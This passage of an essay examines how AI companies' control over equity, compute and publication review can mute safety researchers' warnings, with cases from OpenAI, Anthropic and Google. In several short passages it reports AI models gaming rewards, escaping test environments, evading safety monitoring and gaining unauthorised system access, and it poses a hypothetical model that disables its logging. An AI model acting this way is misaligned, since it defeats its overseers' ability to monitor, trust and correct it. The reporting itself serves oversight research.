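OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but a company rarely needs to carry out a threat that makes nearly everyone sign. The effect on internal dissent is harder to judge. Because the terms were secret, many current employees probably didn't know about them and so couldn't have feared them. But the agreements did stop former colleagues from telling current employees what had gone wrong. Once the terms became public, current employees had good reason to wonder what else the company could do to their shares.

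One OpenAI employee who resigned in June 2024 told Altman in a company-wide Slack channel that leadership's response had "completely broken" his trust. A former employee wrote to ask whether OpenAI would ever exclude people from share sales, saying he needed an answer before he could feel safe from retaliation. He had not received one when CNBC published its report. OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

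### The release, the securities complaint and the open letter

OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements on 23 May 2024, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an agreement, and it removed the clause from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the worker. OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

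The release left open whether OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged people from talking to the government. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to SEC whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers also said that the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

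These were allegations, but the SEC had penalised comparable terms before. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million to settle charges that included requiring departing staff, as a condition of receiving deferred pay, to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency. In both cases, workers had largely earned the money but still needed the employer to hand it over.

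In June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They argued that whistleblower law left out many of the risks that worried them, and asked AI companies to commit to:

- making and enforcing no agreement that bars criticism over risks, and never using vested equity to punish such criticism;
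- giving current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- letting staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliating against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last of these commitments is the most contentious. A company can reasonably worry that an employee will decide too quickly that the other channels have failed, and it can't take back a secret once it is disclosed. But without the commitment, a company could block a warning by not answering it.

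Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, in an interview excerpted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed rigorous debate and had an anonymous hotline. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Two former employees did too, almost two weeks after the company had promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. Those two may have had reasons other than money, but the promise evidently hadn't made everyone comfortable being named.

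### Share sales and vesting since 2024

OpenAI changed its share-sale rules later that June. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former workers would have the same sales limit. In at least two earlier sales, the limits had been $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff. OpenAI also began letting people who had joined competitors take part in its official tender offers, and said it would not enforce the forced-sale clause.

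Current staff kept one advantage, priority when people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that in the next sale, in December 2024, eligible workers held $2 billion of stock but the Japanese investor SoftBank would buy at most $1.6 billion. Every eligible current employee could sell up to $10 million. Former employees could count on only $2 million, the same as their old limit. If everyone had tried to sell everything, former employees would have borne the entire $400 million shortfall.

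Later sales were much larger. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI stock, an average of just under $11 million each, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI itself bought back roughly $7 billion of shares in August 2026. Sales like these give workers savings that the company can't take back, but OpenAI still decides when the next sale happens while it stays private.

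Workers also start to earn equity sooner. OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. According to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to let new staff take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first equity arrived. It was probably thinking of ambitious projects and recruitment, but the same reasoning applies to dissent.

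The protection is modest, though. If a company dismisses a worker five months into a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years, she keeps about $417,000 that she would have lost under the old 12-month cliff, but she still forfeits nearly $3.6 million.

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. He said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. That October Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause existed.

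In November 2026 Anthropic's stock-market listing began to loosen the company's control over share sales. The company priced its shares at $83, more than three times the $25.91 sellers received in a tender offer that April. But staff may sell only 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most must use pre-arranged trading plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. They must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before selling.

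Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports, citing the prospectus, that the staged restrictions apply to both current and former employees. Once they lapse, a former employee can sell to any buyer on the market, so the company can no longer punish a critic by leaving her out of a tender offer. A worker tied to a trading plan, however, can't sell quickly if she warns the public about a dangerous model and the share price drops.

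The listing does not protect unvested equity either. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that outstanding options were worth about $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what holders must pay to exercise them. Of that, $50.1 billion had vested and could be exercised. Divided evenly among the 5,300 employees Anthropic had in September, the remaining $48.1 billion would be about $9 million each. Early employees surely hold much more than recent ones, but the invented $10 million in the decision rule may be close to the real figure for many people.

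### Stock options and financial misreporting

The best-known study of whether equity discourages whistleblowing is an accounting paper, *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal. It compared American companies accused of misreporting their finances with similar companies that had not been accused. The accused companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the years of alleged misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations.

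Options can make employees especially sensitive to bad news. Suppose an employee has the right to buy a share for $30 when the market price is $40. She would gain $10 by using the option now. If a fraud allegation cuts the share price by 25 percent, to $30, that entire gain disappears, while a shareholder loses only a quarter of her money.

The study doesn't show that managers granted options to keep employees quiet. A company that overstates its profits will often have a rising share price and optimistic managers, either of which could lead it to grant more options. The researchers could also study only misreporting that came to light. If options kept some frauds hidden for good, the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

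The result may not carry over directly to AI companies. Financial misreporting is usually illegal, and exposing it directly threatens the share price, but a warning about a model may not involve anything illegal or threaten the share price. Anthropic's outstanding options also had an average exercise price of only $2.89, so at the listing price of $83 they behave almost like ordinary shares. A 25 percent fall in the share price would reduce their value by about 26 percent. The study makes it more plausible that equity discourages warnings at AI companies, but it doesn't show by how much.

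### Whether equity can encourage dissent

Equity could also give workers a reason to raise concerns. A researcher with $10 million in shares would lose money if a dangerous model ruined the company, so they should want to prevent that.

This may not be enough, as some more invented numbers show. If a fault has a 2 percent chance of halving the company's value, it costs her $100,000 in expectation. If her warning has a 10 percent chance of fixing the fault, speaking up is worth $10,000 to her as a shareholder. But if speaking up also carries a 5 percent chance of losing all her shares, that risk costs her $500,000. Giving her more shares doesn't help, because both amounts grow in proportion. The share price also leaves out any harm to the public that the company never has to pay for.

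Equity gives an employee a better incentive to raise concerns if the company can't use her shares to retaliate against her. She then has a small financial reason to prevent a disaster, and the only risk to her shares from speaking up is that her warning could lower their price.

Money that a researcher has already taken out of the company more clearly makes it easier for her to object. With $10 million in the bank, she can lose her job and still pay her rent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, observes that several AI researchers, particularly from Google, resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Their wealth may have given them the freedom to leave. But they may also have waited for their shares to vest before objecting, and a delayed objection would not help a company six days from a launch. Wealthy researchers may also leave instead of staying to argue,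 as Hirschman would predict.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives." He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Coxon's case is weaker evidence about equity than it first appears. Unlike Kokotajlo, he gave up shares he hadn't yet earned, and he still held equity in OpenAI, so he may have been well off already. His OpenAI equity could also give him a financial interest in criticising a competitor, although he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. His case shows that unvested equity doesn't silence everyone, but people who stayed quiet so their shares would vest wouldn't appear in the news.

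Coxon's resignation also doesn't reveal much about Anthropic's internal channels. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Anthropic had said in general terms that it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

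Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said this while still working there and presumably with a good deal of equity at stake, which counts against any claim that equity silences everyone who holds it. But he was senior and hard to replace, and a junior colleague with the same opinion might reasonably have expected a worse reception.

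## Control of computing power and team budgets

Even an employee who has sold enough shares to speak freely depends on her employer for access to unreleased models and the processors needed to test them. Without that access, a safety team can raise a concern but has trouble demonstrating it. Managers can turn down the team's request for compute on the grounds, possibly true, that another team needs it more, without disputing the concern or forbidding anyone from raising it.

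### What a safety team needs compute for

Rare faults take many runs to find. Suppose a model disables its logging in 1 of every 1,000 long tasks. A researcher who runs 40 tasks has a 96 percent chance of missing the fault (0.999^40 ≈ 0.96). She needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If customers run a million such tasks a week, they will encounter it about a thousand times a week.

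Explaining a fault usually takes more computing power than finding it, because the team may have to train a model as well as run one. Anthropic did this to study reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. In a badly built practice environment, the model can collect the reward by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it through simulated security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model tended to break out of its simulated test environment, attack other simulated systems and try to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much.

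The before-and-after comparison makes the experiment persuasive. Without the compute for it, the researchers could only have warned that cheating in training might make a model dangerous, and a hurried manager could have replied that the current models seemed fine. Sceptics now have a specific result to dispute, although the tests were simulations and Anthropic was assessing its own models.

### The Superalignment team

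On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to make AI systems that are much smarter than people follow human intent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. At the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Further down, it promised the same amount "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

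OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the team's compute, based on conversations with half a dozen people familiar with its work. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. They said the team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that the team's share never came close to 20 percent.

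Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra processors for new projects. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

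This procedure works poorly for urgent warnings. A researcher who finds a fault two weeks into a quarter might have to wait eleven weeks for the next budget. If the launch is six days away, a flex request is her only option.

Kahn's account doesn't establish that leadership singled out Superalignment, because it includes no refusal rate for other teams. If OpenAI refused product teams' flex requests just as often, the most likely explanation is that it didn't have enough chips. But in that case, the pledge would have given Superalignment no priority during a shortage, which is when the team needed it.

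The team still got some research done, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. After resigning, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

The team had also lost its most powerful advocate. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, though he remained formally employed at OpenAI until May 2024. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five sources said access got worse after the board dispute. Another said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case even Sutskever's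 influence had not been enough to get the promised compute.

Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep "elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. Such testing also depends on management's priorities. Staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI unveiled that month, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024).

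### How much compute the team received

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Superalignment had received only 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on or closely with the team. A researcher on the team said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips." The blogger Zvi quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16*. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

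The figure fits Kahn's account, but his six sources and the magazine's four may include some of the same people, so the two articles may have fewer than ten sources between them. It is also unclear whether the sources were counting chips or processing power. If the team had 1.5 percent of the chips and each did a third as much work as the company's average chip, its share of the processing power was only 0.5 percent. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the team's quarterly allocations.

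OpenAI responds that it never promised the compute to a single team. In a 2024 letter to US senators, it wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company," and that it was still upholding it. The 2023 announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and had described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safer. In the letter, it described the purpose as "AI safety," which could include those existing efforts.

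The pledge is easier to meet if more kinds of work count toward it. According to Tech Brew, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." A project to stop a chatbot from giving users bad medical advice could reasonably count as safety work, but it wouldn't help anyone control a superintelligent system.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that when Leike complained about the compute, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If their account is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the company's letter. If other teams' work had been fulfilling the pledge, she could have told him so.

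Leike told the magazine that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool." If he was right, it encouraged worried researchers to stay and use what Hirschman called voice, even though the team never received the promised compute. But OpenAI still controlled the compute they needed to make that voice effective.

### What the 20 percent could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the last.

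These readings differ by more than they appear to, because "secured to date" fixed the pledge at the 2023 level while the company kept growing. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in 2023 and that its capacity tripled every year. The table below shows the share of total capacity the pledge would have provided under each reading. The last column assumes the pledge provided 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth.

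| Year | Total capacity | 20 units a year | 5 units a year | Most in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Someone who remembered the pledge as "a fifth of OpenAI's compute" would expect 540 units in the fourth year. Under the pledge's actual wording, the figure would be at most 20, unless "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Slower growth would narrow this gap but not close it. If capacity only doubled each year, 20 units would be 2.5 percent of the total by the fourth year, and 5 units would be about 0.6 percent.

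The 1 to 2 percent reported by *The New Yorker* comes to 1 to 2 units a year when measured against the original 100 units. If capacity tripled steadily over the year, it would have reached about 250 units by the time the team closed, and 1 to 2 percent of that is 2.5 to 5 units. The team fell far short of 20 units a year on either basis. It probably fell short of 5 as well, though the top of the second range reaches 5.

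A small first-year allocation did not break OpenAI's promise if the company could leave most of the compute until the end of the four years. That period runs until July 2027, more than three years after the company dissolved the team. Leike's researchers had no yearly schedule to cite, so when they objected to a quarterly budget, an executive could always say that the rest would come later.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

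Superalignment's end was part of a wider loss of safety staff. In August 2024, former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 people to about 16 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This is one person's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as AGI safety.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team broke up that October. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced the closure together with his own departure. He had been advising the company's executives and board, which he called "essentially my dream job" in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. Quartz reported that the team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the others went to different teams.

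Rosie Campbell, a member of AGI Readiness, later testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the team had studied the risks of AGI and ways to reduce them, and had worried particularly about a few companies gaining too much power. She had left OpenAI soon after the team closed, telling colleagues that she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI more effectively outside the company.

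Altman had announced another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* that the company called this a "routine reorganisation." Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became chief futurist and left OpenAI within about six months.

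Platformer describes Mission Alignment's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. That is a different job from running experiments on how to control AI systems, although some accounts describe the team as Superalignment's successor. Closing Mission Alignment may have removed a group that could remind management of its promises, but the closure is weak evidence of how much compute safety research received.

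### Whether separate safety teams have more influence

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the restructuring. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Critics argue that a safety team inside a research organisation is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

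Chen's argument has some merit. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can see a fault while it is still easy to fix, and she doesn't need to persuade strangers that she understands the system. After OpenAI merged its Superalignment team into its research division in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate might have been a mistake all along, partly because doing so can create an us-versus-them dynamic.

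Superalignment's history also suggests that a separate team isn't necessarily independent. It had its own name, famous leaders and a public pledge, but relied on the vice president of research and other executives for chips. A team that has to ask the research leadership for every extra processor may gain little from being separate, and a protected budget would have helped Superalignment more.

But merging the teams doesn't reduce that dependence and can increase it. The research leadership now controls the safety researchers' assignments and promotions, and probably much of their compute. Twenty-five people on one team can make a joint case for a large experiment. If the company spreads them across ten product teams, each has to persuade their own team's manager, who has to weigh the experiment against the team's deadlines. Outsiders also find it harder to notice when safety work shrinks,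 because they can no longer count a single team's staff and budget.

The case for integration is strongest for technical work like Superalignment's and weaker for AGI Readiness, whose job included advising the board on whether OpenAI was prepared for AGI. Someone assigned to improve a product may influence it a great deal but is badly placed to tell directors that the whole company is moving too fast.

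One way to judge the 2026 merger would be to compare, before and after it, how often safety researchers changed a training run or delayed a launch and how often executives refused them compute. The reorganisation also had downsides. Wired described it as messy, and it came just as OpenAI's models were escaping their test environments and hacking outside systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams at OpenAI, also left that July.

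### Anthropic's transfers of staff and training time

In August 2026, Anthropic gave some rare details of its spending on safety and security, describing specific decisions but not giving a share of total compute. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs that the model was gaming its rewards. The model had started writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Three days of a frontier training run is expensive, so the decision is better evidence of the company's priorities than a general statement that safety matters.

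By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and staff couldn't fix problems as fast as the monitors flagged them. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of them and restored those only after repairing them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. More monitoring therefore doesn't help much if the people who receive the warnings lack the time or inclination to take them seriously.

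In a separate effort starting in early April, the security team directed company-wide work to strengthen Anthropic's defences. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic published the figure of roughly 150 engineers on 31 August.

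The 150 engineers would be about 3 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September, though the company did not say how many researchers moved with them. The transfer shows that a frontier developer can shift a lot of skilled labour quickly when its leaders accept that a problem is urgent. But management had commercial reasons to agree with the security team, since stolen models and customer data would badly hurt the business. A safety researcher who wants the same engineers to test whether the next model is too dangerous to sell would be asking for work whose findings could cost the company money.

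Anthropic acknowledges that even this large effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. The three incidents the company disclosed in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, all happened in an outside evaluator's test environment.

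## Control of what researchers may publish

Suppose the researcher who found the logging fault gets the compute for her two thousand tests. By then the model is on sale, and it switches off its logging in 15 percent of long tasks. The vice-president thanks her but changes nothing. She writes a paper so that researchers elsewhere can check her result and customers can decide whether to keep using the model, but she can't submit it without the company's approval.

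The prospect of publication also gives a warning more weight inside the company. An executive who expects outside experts to read about a fault in three months has a reason to fix it now. If he can block the paper, he can ignore the warning even when the researcher has the better argument.

### How publication review works

The researcher first submits a draft, ideally well before the conference deadline. In 2020 Google required two weeks' notice, according to an email from Jeff Dean, then head of its research division, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Reviewers then look for anything the company has good reason to keep private, such as trade secrets or personal data. If the subject is delicate, lawyers and public relations staff may join them.

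Reviewers can approve the paper, delay it, refuse it or ask for changes. Some changes only correct a figure or a misused legal term. But reviewers might also ask the researcher to replace the product's name with "a large language model," or to drop the 15 percent figure. She would then have a publication, and the company could cite it as proof of openness, but customers could not tell that it was about the model they were using.

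If a lab's reviewers refuse to let a researcher publish a paper, she needs specific reasons and an independent appeal, as she would if the lab rejected any other objection she raised. Without them, she can only go back to the people who turned her down, or publish without permission and probably lose her job.

### Why censorship may leave no rejected papers

When a company refuses to publish papers, many researchers will learn to stop proposing work that they expect it to block. This is harder to detect than a refusal, which at least leaves a draft and an annoyed author.

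Suppose a company's researchers propose 100 studies a year, 20 of which could embarrass it. Reviewers refuse 12 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, or 16 percent overall. The next year, most researchers choose safer topics, and only 5 of the 100 proposals could embarrass the company. Reviewers apply the same standards and refuse 3 of those 5 and 5 of the other 95, or 8 percent overall. An executive could truthfully tell the board that the company was refusing half as many studies as before, even though the number of potentially embarrassing studies that go ahead has dropped from 8 to 2.

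If researchers need approval before they even begin a study, a refusal leaves still less evidence, because there are no findings to leak.

### Timnit Gebru's paper on language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Gebru, four Google colleagues and several outside researchers wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and biases. Fortune (2020) described these models as central to Google's search engine. That November, Google told Gebru to retract the paper or at least remove its employees' names, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020), which draws on an interview with her.

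Dean said the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. In an email to colleagues, Gebru wrote that she had told the policy and public relations staff about the paper before writing it and sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, she said, those staff had only asked her for updates.

Vice reported that an employee group supporting her cited internal data showing that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41 percent came after it. If those figures are right, Google routinely tolerated the lateness it complained about in her case, though it might reasonably have been stricter with a contentious paper.

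Dean also objected to the paper's quality, but poor quality does not explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn instead of revised. He wrote that it ignored research on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias, and he later said it cited environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred." Gebru defended the citation. Even if Dean was right on every point, the authors could have added the missing research and corrected the number, and the conference had its own reviewers to judge the result.

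Dean said the authors had received feedback explaining the decision. Gebru said that her manager could only read her a "privileged and confidential" document, without telling her who had written it, and that Google ignored her detailed written response. Both accounts could be accurate, since a document read once to an author is feedback even if she can't discuss it with its writer.

Gebru told Megan Kacholia, a Google Research vice-president, that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion. According to Dean, her conditions for staying included being told the names of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), she had asked to negotiate a last day after her holiday, and Google cut off her email before she got back.

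Besides the dispute over the paper, Gebru had told an internal mailing list that the company was silencing her and that its diversity efforts were pointless, and Google reportedly considered that email unacceptable from a manager. But whether she resigned or Google fired her, colleagues could see that anyone who pressed for the reasons behind a refusal might end up out of a job.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

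Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reported that Google had added another layer of review that June. According to internal webpages, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing certain topics, including China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through this process.

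Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to portray its technology negatively. One paper was about the systems that choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone," but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The researchers removed every reference to Google products. They had warned in the draft that the technology could promote disinformation and unfair results, but in the published version they wrote instead that it could promote accurate information and fairness.

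In another paper, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source.

The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Getting it published took more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) quotes an email about the edits that Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, later sent to hundreds of colleagues. Carlini wrote that lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks," and had required the authors to delete references to Google technology and their finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content.

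Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had corrected inaccurate legal terms. That could explain why they removed "breach," another word on Carlini's list, but "concerns" is not a legal term. Google still published the paper, and a reader could learn from it that language models leak personal data.

### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal and Google's reforms

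Google put Mitchell on leave in January 2021 while it investigated her for moving electronic files outside the company. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that it dismissed her on 19 February. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. These accounts are compatible, because an employee who expects a dispute has good reason to collect evidence, even though her employer has good reason to stop staff from copying its files. To judge whether Google retaliated, an outsider would need to know how it had treated other employees who moved similar files.

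On the same day, Google's research executives held a staff meeting about the review process. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing" and assigned Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google would introduce a questionnaire to assess each project's risks by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean also said in a memo, reported in CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, that the company should have handled Gebru's departure with more sensitivity.

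Clearer rules would help researchers predict which papers would meet objections. That could reassure them or help them avoid controversial subjects. None of the changes Reuters reported gave authors a right to know who had reviewed their work or to appeal to someone independent. After Gebru's exit, her team had written to management that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests," which a questionnaire doesn't ensure.

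### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google later merged its Brain research group into DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to wait six months to release "strategic" papers on generative AI and often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

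Google has an obvious commercial reason for an embargo on new methods. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and competitors including OpenAI built their products on it. One current researcher said they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

But the scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for this, because a bad test score gives competitors little to copy. But DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so its reviewers were not simply hiding Google's faults. They may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses.

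Carlini left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Willison (2025), in *5th March 2025*, attributes the move partly to his frustration with how hard it had become to publish there. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) describes the old Google Brain as by far the best place to do research in an open environment. His departure is modest evidence that the restrictions affected security research as well as commercially valuable methods. It also shows that a well-known researcher can respond to them by leaving, which someone less sought after might not be able to do.

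### OpenAI's economic research team

Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, resigned in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relays accounts from *WIRED*'s sources that he wrote in a farewell message that his team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm." At least one other member of the team had also left. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* reports that four sources told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's economic harms, such as lost jobs.

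OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji, its first chief economist, and that this work covered disruption as well as benefits. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to lead their own projects. That could make the team more independent, provided those economists can publish whatever they find.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on "hard subjects." He said he didn't think OpenAI should avoid talking about them, but that it was "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for the outcomes. A researcher could take this as encouragement to propose remedies, or as a hint that a paper predicting job losses should wait until the company had a remedy. During a year's delay, legislators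 would have to write labour policy without the paper, even if the delay seemed sensible to management.

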